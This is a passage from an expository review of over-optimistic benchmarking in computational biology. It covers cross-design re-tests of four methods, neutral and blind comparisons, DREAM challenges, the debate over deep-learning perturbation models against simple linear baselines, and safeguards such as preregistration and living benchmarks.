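Pawel and colleagues kept AINET fixed and changed the test. Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, had earlier shown the effect of adjusting the method as well. Their task was to use gene activity to classify patients, for instance by type of disease. They started from linear discriminant analysis, which uses the average activity of each gene in each class and the correlations between genes. Nobody can estimate all those correlations reliably with thousands of genes and few patients, so they pulled the estimates towards a pattern in which only genes from the same functional group are correlated, and took the groups from a public database. They described this as a "promising idea", but it did not reduce the error rate.

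They tested it on four real datasets in 12 settings, which combined three ways of selecting genes with four numbers of genes, from 100 to 1,000. They also tried ten variants of the method, which differed, for example, in how they treated genes that belonged to several groups. For each dataset, they picked the setting with the lowest error for the original method and then the best variant in that setting. They then applied each winning combination to the other three datasets. For each dataset, the last column of the table gives the average error of the three combinations chosen on the other datasets.

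| Dataset | Patients | Error in the best setting | Error with the best variant as well | Average error with choices made on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia (Golub) | 72 | 2.8% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 22 | 15.9% | 12.9% | 22.5% |
| Breast cancer (Wang) | 286 | 37.5% | 34.2% | 36.4% |
| Prostate cancer (Singh) | 102 | 8.1% | 7.8% | 13.6% |

The error was always higher when the choices came from other datasets. The gap was largest, at almost ten percentage points, for the dataset with only 22 patients. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between datasets, because the best number of genes may differ between diseases. But a developer who reported only the tuned result would overstate how well the method works in general.

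Here too, the size of the lead depended on what the method was compared with. On the 22-patient dataset, the tuned method's error rate was 26.9 points lower than that of a support vector machine, a widely used classifier, but only 1.7 points lower than that of a closely related method that simply pulled all correlations towards zero. Across the four datasets, the lead over this related method ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 points, even after all the tuning. As with AINET, the most informative comparison was with the same method without the new ingredient.

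Jelizarow and colleagues recommended testing a finished method on datasets that its developers had not used. This helps detect tuning to a particular dataset, because chance patterns in one dataset will mostly be absent from another. But new data from the altered simulator would not have exposed AINET, because AINET really did outperform the remaining competing methods on such data.

### Rankings and clusters

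*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) is the re-analysis of 13 survival-prediction methods in which almost any method could reach almost any rank. It needed no new method or data. It formed eight subsets of the original study's 18 cancer datasets by splitting them at the median of one property at a time, such as the number of patients or variables. Each subset still contained 8 to 10 datasets, enough for a benchmark paper to look credible.

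They also compared four ways of handling failed runs, a choice that authors often do not report. Their main score was a version of the Brier score on which random prediction gets 0.25. Suppose a method scores 0.15 when it works but fails in 30% of runs. If researchers replace the missing scores with the average of the successful runs, its overall score stays at 0.15, but if they use 0.25 instead, it rises to 0.18. A competing method that always works and scores 0.16 would lose under the first rule and win under the second. Both rules have a rationale, so a referee could hardly call either wrong.

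*Over-optimistic evaluation and reporting of novel cluster algorithms* (Ullmann, Beer and colleagues, 2022) extended the demonstrations to clustering, in which a program groups similar objects without labelled examples. The study used Rock, a real algorithm. Beer and others had introduced it in 2019 as better than its competitors, but later studies did not find it better in general. Ullmann and colleagues searched for favourable datasets, settings and competing algorithms, and found specific scenarios in which Rock still outperformed the others. For artificial data, they could also vary the noise, the number of dimensions and the random seed.

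Clustering is also vulnerable because developers often test on data whose true groups they know, and may use that knowledge to choose settings such as the number of clusters. Users don't know the true groups, so they will probably get worse results than the developers reported.

### Ease is not frequency

These demonstrations show that researchers can produce a false or exaggerated win with ordinary, defensible-looking choices, but not how often developers do so. Pawel and colleagues manipulated their study on purpose, which they consider far from the norm, and Ullmann and colleagues did not try to measure the bias in the clustering literature. Most developers presumably search less single-mindedly for a win, but they may work on a method for years and try far more versions than anyone tried for these papers.

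The published demonstrations may also make it look easier than it usually is to make a useless method look good, because a team that tried and failed would have had a less striking paper to publish.

Re-tests of published methods give more direct evidence of how often their superiority is overstated. Ullmann and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues repeated the evaluations of new deep-learning methods for recommending products or films. When they added simple, long-known methods to the comparison and tuned them as carefully as the new ones, most of the new methods no longer performed better.

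## Re-testing four methods on each other's study designs

Anyone who re-tests a published method must also choose data, competing methods and scores, and those choices can favour one side. Nießl and colleagues avoided most of them in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, a 2022 preprint that the *Biometrical Journal* published in 2024. They took two methods for the same task and tested each using the study design from the paper that introduced the other, an approach they called cross-design validation. They did this for two tasks, covering four methods, none of which they had developed.

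Nießl and colleagues first ran each team's code to check that it reproduced the published results. This requirement excluded most candidate papers, because the developers had shared code for using their method but not for repeating their comparison, or links were broken and files missing. They stopped searching when they had two usable papers per task. The four teams were therefore unusually open, and perhaps more careful than most.

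### Grouping cancer patients

The first task was to divide patients with one kind of cancer into subtypes, using several types of molecular data at once. Nobody knows the true subtypes, so developers check whether the groups differ in outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival time.

PINSPlus, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds small random disturbances to the data and looks for groups of patients that stay together despite them. NEMO, which Rappoport and Shamir introduced the same year, measures how similar patients are within each type of data, averages these similarities and uses the averages to group the patients. It can include patients who lack one type of data.

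Both teams used data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, but designed quite different tests. Nguyen and colleagues used 34 datasets, three rival methods and one criterion, whether survival differed significantly between the groups. Rappoport and Shamir used ten datasets, nine rivals and four scores, two for survival and two for clinical variables such as the patient's age and tumour progression. Nießl and colleagues could not get two of the nine rivals to run and left them out.

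PINSPlus found significant survival differences in 25 of the 34 datasets on its own developers' design, while the best rival found them in 12. On NEMO's design, PINSPlus ranked sixth of eight methods for the average strength of the survival differences and fourth for the average number of clinical variables that differed between groups. NEMO had a narrower lead on its own design but kept it on the other design, with significant differences in 16 of the 34 datasets.

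### Finding genes that differ

The second task was to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The raw data are counts of RNA fragments from each gene. Some samples yield more fragments in total than others, so most methods first rescale the counts, a step called normalisation. If that step goes wrong, unchanged genes can appear to differ.

SFMEB, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not use normalisation. It represents each gene's measurements as a point, draws the smallest possible ball around the points for genes known not to differ, and reports the genes whose points fall outside.

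Osabe, Shimizu and Kadota (2021), in *Differential expression analysis using a model-based gene clustering algorithm for RNA-seq data*, introduced the other method, MBCdeg. It sorts genes into a preset number of clusters, usually three: more active in the first group of samples, more active in the second, and unchanged. Each cluster $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, which gives the typical activity of its genes in each group relative to their overall mean, on a logarithmic scale. MBCdeg takes the cluster with the smallest

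$$\lVert\mu_k\rVert_2=\sqrt{\mu_{k1}^2+\mu_{k2}^2}$$

as the unchanged one, and ranks genes by how unlikely they are to belong to it. Makino, Shimizu and Kadota (2023), in *Enhanced clustering-based differential expression analysis method for RNA-seq data*, give an example with 2,000 artificial genes and a later version of the method. The centres were (0.81, −0.81), (−0.98, 0.98) and (0.12, −0.12). The third is only 0.17 from zero, so the method correctly treated its 1,603 genes as unchanged. If it picks the wrong cluster, it can turn the ranking nearly upside down.

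Both teams tested mainly on simulated data and used the same score, the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random gene that truly differs above a random gene that does not. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a ranking that tends to reverse the correct order gives less than 0.5.

SFMEB had the highest median AUC in 13 of its developers' 15 simulation settings, but SFMEB came last in 17 of the 24 settings in MBCdeg's design. MBCdeg did well on its own design when no more than 45% of the genes differed. In some settings with 55% or more, it often scored below 0.25, which Osabe and colleagues had discussed at length. MBCdeg came last in 10 of the 15 settings in SFMEB's design.

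| Method | On its own developers' design | On the other design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Significant survival differences in 25 of 34 datasets (best rival: 12) | Sixth of eight on average strength of survival differences, fourth on average number of clinical variables |
| NEMO | First, or tied for first, on three of four scores and second on the other | Significant survival differences in 16 of 34 datasets (best rival: 12) |
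| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings, clearly first in 5 |
| MBCdeg | Good with up to 45% of genes differing, unreliable above that | Last in 10 of 15 settings, second in 4 |

Three of the four methods thus did worse on the other design. The reproduced figures supported all four teams' conclusions that their method performed well, so fabricated or irreproducible results cannot explain the difference. The PINSPlus results matched except for one p-value for a rival method. The NEMO results differed slightly, and so did the gene-expression results, partly because Zhou and colleagues had not shared a random seed or their software versions.

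Nießl and colleagues found one real error, which had worked against the developers. Zhou and colleagues had used a program that, by default, automatically chooses whether high or low values indicate a differing gene. When it chooses wrongly, it reports 1 minus the correct AUC, so 0.3 becomes 0.7. This had raised only the rivals' scores. After the correction, SFMEB's lead on its own design was larger than Zhou and colleagues had claimed.

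### Data, rivals and scores

Nießl and colleagues swapped the parts of the study designs one at a time to find out which part mattered. In the cancer task, the data, the competing methods and the scores could each come from either paper, which makes $2^3 = 8$ combinations for each method. In the gene task, there were only four combinations because both papers used the AUC.

In both tasks, the choice of datasets affected the rankings most. PINSPlus ranked first on every survival score on its own developers' datasets, regardless of the rivals and scores used. On NEMO's datasets, it was among the worst on survival, and it was average on the clinical scores throughout. In the gene task, changing the rivals hardly affected the ranks of SFMEB and MBCdeg, partly because the two papers had some rivals in common.

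This is surprising for PINSPlus, because its own test included all ten cancers in NEMO's test. PINSPlus found significant survival differences in nine of the ten on its developers' versions of the datasets. For eight of the ten, the two versions contained almost the same number of patients. They differed much more in how the teams had prepared the data. For example, Nguyen and colleagues kept about 364,000 measurements of DNA methylation per breast cancer patient, while Rappoport and Shamir kept the 5,000 that varied most. Nießl and colleagues concluded that data preparation was the main reason for the difference in performance.

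NEMO's result also depended on the design, but less so. It came first or second on every score in six of the eight combinations. It did considerably worse on two scores when it ran on PINSPlus's datasets with the scores and longer list of rivals that NEMO's own developers used. Its success on the full PINSPlus design therefore seems partly due to that design's short list of rivals.

A rival method that appears in both papers may have been run differently in each. Both cancer papers included a method called SNF, but one team capped it at 5 groups and the other at 15, and the teams used different rules for choosing the number. SNF's results differed considerably between the two versions, though neither was consistently better. Both gene papers included the widely used program edgeR, but Zhou and colleagues ran three different procedures under that name, and only one was close to the standard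 program.

### Inexperienced users and different purposes

Optimistic bias could explain why three methods did worse. Their developers may have chosen a test that suited the method, or adjusted the method to do well on the test. Nießl and colleagues did not suspect the four teams of choosing a favourable test, but could not rule it out. They also proposed two explanations that don't involve developers favouring their own methods.

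One possible explanation is expertise, since developers know how to set up their own method and outsiders may run it badly. Nießl and colleagues fixed all settings before they saw any results, mostly by copying those in the original papers. This kept them from favouring any method, but a setting that works on one dataset may be poor on another. They thought the developers of PINSPlus, for example, might have normalised the data from NEMO's study before using it. Losing the developers' expertise should harm the re-tested method more than its rivals, because the original developers were probably not experts on the rivals either.

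The other explanation is that the method may not be meant for the kind of data or question in the new test. In 12 of SFMEB's 15 simulation settings, each group contained only one sample. Neither edgeR nor DESeq2, another standard program, is intended for such data, and Osabe and colleagues had not said whether MBCdeg was suitable for it. Most of those settings also contained genes that were completely inactive in one group, which MBCdeg's developers had not simulated. Nießl and colleagues left out some tests that clearly did not fit, such as comparisons of three groups, which SFMEB does not seem to be meant for. They also left out patients with missing types of data, because PINSPlus cannot handle them. NEMO held up even though this removed the data on which its lead had been largest.

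The detailed results favour different explanations for different methods. For SFMEB, the field of application explains a good deal. SFMEB clearly won in five settings of MBCdeg's design. In those settings, many genes differed and most of them were more active in the same group. Normalisation easily goes wrong under these conditions, and SFMEB doesn't need it. Its AUC stayed near 0.65 in all 24 settings, and its rank changed mainly because the rivals did better or worse. But the lowest median AUC in its own paper was 0.72, so SFMEB also did worse in absolute terms on MBCdeg's design, and the rivals' performance cannot explain that.

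MBCdeg did worst on the new design in four settings where at least 60% of the genes differed in expression, a weakness its developers had already reported. Nießl and colleagues also tried other numbers of clusters in nine settings where the developers' advice suggested doing so, but the AUC did not improve. Their inexperience with the method is therefore a less likely cause of the poor results, although they tried only a few values.

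The PINSPlus result is the hardest to explain without assuming that the original test favoured the method. The new test used the same cancers, the same archive and the same types of data, yet PINSPlus lost its lead on survival, which its developers had also tested. Better settings might have restored the lead. The developers may also have unknowingly fitted the method to one way of preparing the data.

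NEMO, the method that held up, was also the only one whose developers had fixed its test beforehand. Rappoport and Shamir published a comparison of existing methods in 2018, intending it to be neutral, and later added NEMO's results to it. They could hardly have chosen that design to suit a method they had yet to publish. But they knew the benchmark when they finished NEMO and could still have adjusted the method to it, so fixing the test beforehand removes only one of the two sources of bias.

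### Why the explanations are hard to separate

According to Sauer, an ideal check for bias would have several neutral teams repeat a study, keeping its research question but making their own reasonable choices about everything else. Original conclusions that were consistently more favourable than theirs would indicate optimistic bias. Sauer sees two obstacles to such a check.

First, papers rarely state precisely which data their claims cover. Suppose developers simulate data in which 30% of the genes differ and conclude that their method finds such genes better than its rivals. A second team simulates data in which 60% differ, and the method does worse than its rivals. This refutes the original claim if it was about all gene studies, but not if it was about only those in which few genes differ. The developers may know which they meant, but readers can't tell from the paper. Nor can anyone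 expect developers to list every kind of data on which their method might fail.

The second obstacle is that expertise and partiality tend to go together. A fair repetition needs people who know the method as well as its developers do but don't care whether it wins. Someone who has used PINSPlus for years would run it well, but has probably stayed with it because they think highly of it. An outsider has no such attachment but is more likely to choose poor settings, so if the method does worse, the cause could be less enthusiasm, less skill or both. Researchers cannot easily adjust for this because there is no agreed measure of expertise. Sauer suggests starting with a rough scale based on years of experience, variety of practical use and theoretical understanding.

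The cause may matter less than the result to someone choosing a method, because most users are not experts and have limited use for a method that works only for its developers. Nießl and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give concrete advice on settings or have the software choose them automatically. The cause matters more to anyone who wants to reform how developers test methods, because a rule against selective reporting will not help inexperienced users.

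### What four methods can establish

The experiment shows that a well-reasoned change of data can make a method lose its lead, even when the new data come from the same archive. It does not show how often this happens. If no design favoured its own developers' method, each method would be equally likely to do better or worse on the other design than on its own. The probability that at least three of four independent methods would do worse is then 5/16, or 31%, and the probability that all four would is 1/16, or about 6%.

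Selection by journals further weakens the count as evidence of bias, and does the same to the fall from 94.7% to 64.3% that Buchka and colleagues found in their survey. The cross-design experiment adds to that survey by examining each case in detail, and the details suggest that the causes differ from method to method.

The other team's design is not a neutral standard either. That team may have chosen data that suit its own method, which would put the re-tested method at a disadvantage, or weak competing methods, which would give it an advantage. Each method was also re-tested on only one new design. Nießl and colleagues warned against concluding from this that any of the four is good or bad in general, and expected further designs to give substantially different results.

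### The admission about MBCdeg

In a 2023 preprint, Makino, Shimizu and Kadota admitted that they had claimed high performance for MBCdeg because a new method needs some merit to be published. Sauer quotes this admission, which does not appear in the final paper. Shimizu and Kadota had co-written the original MBCdeg paper, so they were describing their own work.

The admission is good evidence that publication pressure affected what the developers claimed, but not that they manipulated the test. Osabe and colleagues had reported the settings in which MBCdeg failed. They had also generated their data with the software package for TCC, an older method from the same group, under conditions that TCC's normalisation was designed for. They regarded MBCdeg's success against TCC under those conditions as their main contribution.

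In the final paper, Makino and colleagues cited the cross-design experiment, but only as one of several studies that simulate data in which more than half the genes differ. They acknowledged that MBCdeg generally does significantly worse on such data and presented a new version, MBCdeg3, with a different normalisation. They tested it in 16 settings from their group's simulator, found that it did best overall, and recommended it over the earlier versions. They did not test it on SFMEB's design, on which the original MBCdeg had done badly.

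A year later, Ichikawa and Kadota (2024), in *MBCdeg4*, used the same simulator to recommend a fourth version over the first three, though they advised using the second when fewer than half of the genes differ. They acknowledged that the newer versions cope better when most genes differ because of a mistake that happens to help, in which the clustering program is given a type of scaling factor it was probably not designed to receive. They had not yet compared the versions directly on real data.

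## Neutral and blind comparisons in computational biology

One group developed all four versions of MBCdeg and tested them mainly on data from its own simulator. Boulesteix and colleagues argued in 2013 that developers should treat such tests as illustrations of a method's promise and leave the actual comparison to other teams.

### Neutral authors and rational choices

Boulesteix and colleagues set three criteria for a neutral comparison study: its main purpose is the comparison itself, its authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose methods, data and scores rationally. A researcher who published a new method six months ago is probably less neutral than a statistical consultant who has often used several of the competing methods. To choose rationally, authors could include only methods used in at least three applied studies and sample datasets from a larger collection that represents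 the field.

Boulesteix and colleagues drew a parallel with clinical research. Phase I and II trials are small, early tests of a treatment's safety and promise. Phase III trials compare it with the standard treatment in many patients, and phase IV trials follow it in ordinary use. A paper that introduces a method resembles an early trial, and a neutral comparison resembles a phase III or IV trial. Nobody would accept medical journals publishing only early trials, but data-analysis journals often considered neutral comparisons unworthy of publication. The parallel has limits, as Boulesteix and colleagues acknowledged, because new algorithms cost less to develop than drugs and rarely endanger anyone directly. Drug companies also need phase III results before regulators let them sell a drug, whereas developers can release software without a neutral test.

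Researchers therefore have little incentive to do this work. Only 12 of the 55 papers in the 2013 survey were pure comparisons. Boulesteix and colleagues replied that readers often consult and cite good comparisons, so publishing them need not reduce a journal's impact.

A neutral study can still use too few datasets to detect a real difference between methods. The papers in the survey used a median of five datasets. Suppose one method's true average lead is two percentage points, and the lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of five points. A study would then need about 50 datasets for an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level. Boulesteix and colleagues mention one comparison that used 65, but most comparisons used ten or fewer.

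### Separate teams for data and methods

Neutral authors can still have expectations about which method will perform best. Kreutz, Can and colleagues (2020), in *A Blind and Independent Benchmark Study for Detecting Differentially Methylated Regions in Plants*, reduced the influence of these expectations by dividing the work. One group simulated the data, and another chose the methods' settings without seeing how the first group had made the data.

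The task was to find stretches of plant DNA where methylation differs between groups of samples. Researchers measure methylation by treating DNA with bisulfite, which changes unmethylated copies of the letter C but not methylated ones, and then sequencing the DNA. The precision depends on coverage, the number of DNA fragments read at each position. If half of the copies are methylated, the estimated methylation level has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five fragments and 7 points with 50.

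Kreutz and colleagues first analysed real data from four plants in three taxonomic groups. They described the coverage, noise and typical methylation levels, and how common, long and pronounced the differing regions were. They then simulated datasets to match these properties as closely as possible, and used them to compare seven programs: metilene, methylKit, MOABS, DMRcate, Defiant, BSmooth and MethylSig.

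Metilene did best in most settings, but not all. Coverage and the spread of region lengths helped predict which program would do best, and Kreutz and colleagues turned these findings into a decision tree for users. A biologist knows the coverage before choosing a program, but can estimate the spread of lengths only after a first search for regions.

The division of labour kept the people who ran the programs from adjusting the settings until a favourite found the planted regions, but it could not ensure that the simulation was fair. Simulated data can match real data in coverage and noise but differ in a property that nobody measured, such as how similar neighbouring positions are, and that difference may favour one program. Blinding also does not give anyone more experience with the seven programs.

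### Challenges with hidden answers

In a challenge, developers run their own methods, so nobody can blame a poor result on an inexperienced user. The organisers withhold the answers until all predictions are in. The Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods (DREAM) took this format from CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* (Prill, Marbach and colleagues, 2010) describes its third round, DREAM3. Forty teams had three months in 2008 to submit predictions for four tasks, and the assessors scored the predictions without knowing who had made them or how.

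The most popular task, with 29 teams, was to work out which genes regulate which. Marbach took small networks from the known gene networks of the bacterium *E. coli* and of yeast, and simulated the genes' activity with equations. There were five networks of each size: 10, 50 and 100 genes. The teams received activity levels for normal cells and for cells in which one gene at a time was missing or half as active, as well as measurements over time after a disturbance. All the data contained random noise.

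Each team ranked all possible links from most to least certain. A network of 100 genes has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible links, because gene A can regulate gene B without B regulating A. Between 119 and 551 of them were real.

The organisers scored each team's ranked list of links in two ways. The first score was the AUC, which here is the probability that a team ranked a random real link above a random false one. The second was the area under the curve of precision against recall. At each point down the list, precision is the share of links so far that are real, and recall is the share of all real links that have appeared so far. The area is 1 for a perfect list. For a random list it is roughly the share of possible links that are real, or 0.013 in a network with 125 real links among 9,900 possible ones.

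To see how easily a team could have got its scores by guessing, the organisers compared them with those of 100,000 random lists. This gave a p-value for each score and network. They averaged the p-values over the five networks of each size, using the geometric mean, and combined the two results into

$$S=-\tfrac12\log_{10}\left(p_{\text{AUC}}\;p_{\text{PR}}\right),$$

so that one more point means a p-value ten times smaller.

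| Genes per network | Teams | Teams no better than chance on the AUC | Winner's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 26 | 5.12 |
| 50 | 27 | 14 | 39.83 |
| 100 | 22 | 8 | Too high to calculate |

A team from Yale won at all three network sizes, but many others did no better than guessing. The 10-gene networks are a weak test, because with only 90 possible links a moderately good method is hard to distinguish from guessing. But 8 of the 22 teams also did no better than guessing on the largest networks, where skill is easiest to detect. Prill and colleagues thought some of the unsuccessful teams had probably used published methods that had passed experimental tests.

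After the challenge, the organisers tried a very simple method of their own. For each pair of genes, they calculated how unusual the activity of gene B was in cells without gene A:

$$z_{AB}=\frac{x_B^{(A)}-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}.$$

Here $x_B^{(A)}$ is B's activity in cells without A, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of B's activity across all strains. Ranking the links by the size of $z$ would have come second on the 10-gene networks, first on the 50-gene networks and joint first on the 100-gene networks. This was not a blind entry, because the organisers already knew the answers, but the formula has no settings to tune to them. Prill and colleagues concluded that the Yale team had won mainly by treating the noise correctly.

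The same result supports a common objection to challenges, that they reward fitting a method to one task. The simulated networks had no feedback loops, and removing a gene strongly affected its direct targets but had little effect further away. These conditions suit the $z$ formula. Prill and colleagues also ran a well-known algorithm from several prominent publications. It did no better than chance, and they found that the signal it relies on was almost absent from the simulated data. Teams that had done well in the previous round, on a similar task with data from a different simulator, did not do well in DREAM3. The organisers wrote that DREAM identifies "the best teams with respect to specific challenges, not the best algorithms".

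Prill and colleagues declined to name the well-known algorithm, citing DREAM's principle of doing no harm. They also identified most unsuccessful teams only by number. Anonymity probably makes developers more willing to enter, but users then cannot learn which published methods failed.

Organisers can also make mistakes that the teams cannot see. In another DREAM3 task, teams had to identify four proteins from measurements in single cells, and no team did significantly better than chance. The teams had understood from the task description that each measurement covered one form of a protein, but two of the four covered all forms together. The error became known only after the scoring.

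### Deep learning against simple addition

Organisers of a challenge depend on developers to take part, but neutral researchers can test any method with public code. They recently did this with models that predict the effects of a perturbation, an intervention such as switching a cell's genes on or off. Reliable predictions would spare biologists many experiments. Several of these models are foundation models, large neural networks that first learn general patterns from the gene activity of millions of cells.

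*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. One test used data from an experiment that activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in a cancer cell line. The models learned from all the single activations and half of the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this test with five random divisions of the pairs.

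They compared the models with two deliberately simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other adds up the effects of the two single activations:

$$\hat y^{\,\text{add}} = y^{A}+y^{B}-y^{\varnothing},$$

where $y^{A}$ and $y^{B}$ are the average activity levels with gene A or gene B activated, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the level in untreated cells. If a gene's level is 5 in untreated cells, 6 with A and 7 with B, the rule predicts 8 with both. The levels are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the effects.

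All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule, which uses no data on pairs. The main score was the distance between predicted and observed levels for the 1,000 most active genes. Other scores and selections of genes gave the same overall result.

The additive rule cannot predict interactions, where the joint effect of two perturbations differs from the sum of their separate effects. Predicting interactions is the main reason to want a complex model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbation pair and a measured gene. No model identified them better than the no-change rule. That rule can find some because its predictions differ most from the sum where the sum is large, and real joint effects are often smaller than the sum.

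A second test used genes that the models had never seen perturbed. Here Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used another simple rule, which predicts the average activity over all perturbations in the training data, and a linear model:

$$Y \approx G\,W P^{\top} + b.$$

$Y$ holds the activity of every measured gene under every perturbation, and $b$ is each gene's average. The rows of $G$ describe the measured genes and the rows of $P$ describe the perturbed genes, with ten numbers per gene. Training finds the matrix $W$ that links $G$ and $P$. To predict the effect of a new perturbation, the linear model uses the perturbed gene's ten numbers from $G$. This works because the experiment also measured that gene's activity. None of the deep models in this test consistently beat either the average or the linear model.

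They also put the descriptions of genes that scGPT and GEARS had learned into the linear model, which then predicted as well as or better than scGPT and GEARS themselves. Only a linear model whose $P$ came from a different perturbation dataset consistently beat all other approaches.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had not developed the deep models and might have run them badly, but they did more than most to prevent this. They followed the developers' tutorials and default settings where possible, and asked the developers to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the published figures come from the original code. UCE had no function for simulating a perturbation, so the team gave it the true activity levels of the perturbed genes, which could only help it. However, they limited each model's training on the new data to three days, which allowed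 scFoundation only five passes through the data.

Favourable data cannot explain the result either, because all four datasets came from the papers that had introduced GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation. Only the competing methods changed here, whereas in the cross-design experiment methods lost their lead mainly when the data changed. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* tested predictions for unseen single perturbations by comparing GEARS with CPA (which was not designed for that task), a rule that predicts no change, and a model that spreads effects along an estimated gene network. It left out the most informative rival, the average response, much as the AINET demonstration left out the elastic net. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's original comparison seems to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation.

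Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber had published a regression method for single-cell data in the same year, so they were not complete outsiders to linear modelling, but they did not include it in the comparison. Other teams got similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues, 2025) found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

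*Nature Methods* published the paper by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, so leading journals accept comparison work, at least when it contradicts prominent claims. A re-test that confirmed those claims might have been harder to publish. If so, the published re-tests make new methods look somewhat worse than they are.

### The dispute over scores

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attributed deep models' poor results to the scores used to evaluate them. They checked 13 scores on 14 datasets using a negative control, which is a prediction with no information about the particular perturbation, such as the average, and a positive control, which is a prediction that should score very well. If a score hardly separates the two controls, a tie between a deep model and the average means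 little. Miller and colleagues found that common scores, including the mean squared error, often failed this check, while scores that weight genes or rank predictions passed it. On the scores that passed, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear predictions, and sometimes the additive rule as well.

The problem arises because most perturbations change few genes, as *Needles in the Haystack* (2026) explains. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. The no-change rule has a total squared error of 20. A model that predicts the 20 changes exactly but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 980 genes has an error of about 39. The model scores almost twice as badly, although only it found the affected genes.

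Counting only the 20 changed genes would reverse the ranking, with an error of 0 for the model and 20 for the no-change rule. But a model that predicted a change of one unit in every gene would then also score perfectly. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a set of slides that discusses the reply, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) made this objection to scores restricted to the most affected genes, and they listed a drawback for every other score they considered. For example, correlating predicted and observed changes from untreated cells inflates the score of the average prediction when most perturbations shift the cells in the same direction. Measuring changes from the average perturbed cell avoids this, but the result is harder to interpret, and it is unclear what a good baseline would be.

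Those who defend the models are not neutral either. Scientist Live's *Research shows value of virtual cell models* identifies Miller as head of machine learning at Shift Bioscience, a company that searches for genes that could rejuvenate cells. A related paper, *Diversity by Design* (2025), introduced a weighted error for training models and new scores for judging them. Training models on the genes that matter is reasonable, but a model trained to get the most affected genes right will tend to do well on any score that emphasises them. Whoever chooses both the training and the score therefore has the same advantage as a developer who builds the benchmark for their own method.

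The two groups disagree less about pairs of genes than their titles suggest. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored the pairs on only the most affected genes, and the additive rule still did best. Miller and colleagues reported that deep models beat that rule only in some cases. The groups disagree more about unseen single perturbations, where which methods do better depends on whether a user wants accurate levels for all genes or a short list of the genes that will change. A biologist looking for drug targets may well prefer the list.

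Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear baseline beat every deep model tested on one widely used dataset, but the score it used resembles a correlation that Miller and colleagues consider poorly calibrated. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) introduces a linear method, BiPert, and reports that it outperforms deep models on benchmarks from the papers on two earlier methods, COMPASS and ExPert. BiPert's developers have a stake in this result, but using other developers' benchmarks removed much of their freedom to choose the data. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

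Whichever score is right, future papers on pairs of genes should include the additive rule. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (2026) calls it the decisive control for such predictions, but adds that the negative results do not show that deep models cannot work.

### Smaller safeguards and their costs

Developers can reduce bias in comparisons they run themselves by preregistering a plan, as Pawel and colleagues did before they tested AINET. Preregistration protects less against bias in simulations than in clinical trials, because a developer can run the simulation privately, see which method performs best and then register a favourable design. An outsider could generate fresh data after registration, but a developer who had already tried the same data-generating process would still know roughly what to expect.

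Another safeguard is to hide the methods' names from the person who analyses the scores. For example, a colleague runs six methods and labels the results A to F. The analyst decides how to treat failed runs and how to average the scores, writes down the ranking and only then learns the names. If a result looks suspicious, the analyst has to ask for a check without knowing whose method produced it, so every method gets the same care in debugging. Blinding requires a second person with time to run the methods, and an experienced analyst may recognise a method by its running time or its typical failures. Blinding also cannot correct a biased choice of data, because the data are chosen before the methods are run.

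Some benchmarking teams include developers of several competing methods. Each developer can choose the settings for their own method, so it isn't run by an inexperienced user, and each has a reason to object to data that favour a rival. However, negotiations within these teams are long, and the members may settle on easy data on which none of their methods does badly.

Researchers can also generate data from each method's assumptions in turn. Suppose method A scores 0.90 and method B 0.85 on data that follow A's assumptions, while A scores 0.70 and B 0.88 on data that follow B's. Either developer could claim to have the better method by reporting only one of the two tests. Based on both tests, B is the safer choice for users who don't know which assumptions hold, because it trails by at most 0.05, while A trails by as much as 0.18. But some methods, such as random forests, don't specify how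 the data arise, and real data may follow neither set of assumptions.

### Benchmarks that grow

All these safeguards apply to one study at a time, and the next developer can start again with new data. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe propose a shared collection of simulated data, methods and scores for each task. The founders gather those used in earlier papers. Anyone who then develops a method runs it on the existing data and adds the results, and anyone who contributes a new data-generating process runs the existing methods on it. New methods and new data are thus added separately. Developers also save work because they don't have to rerun competing methods.

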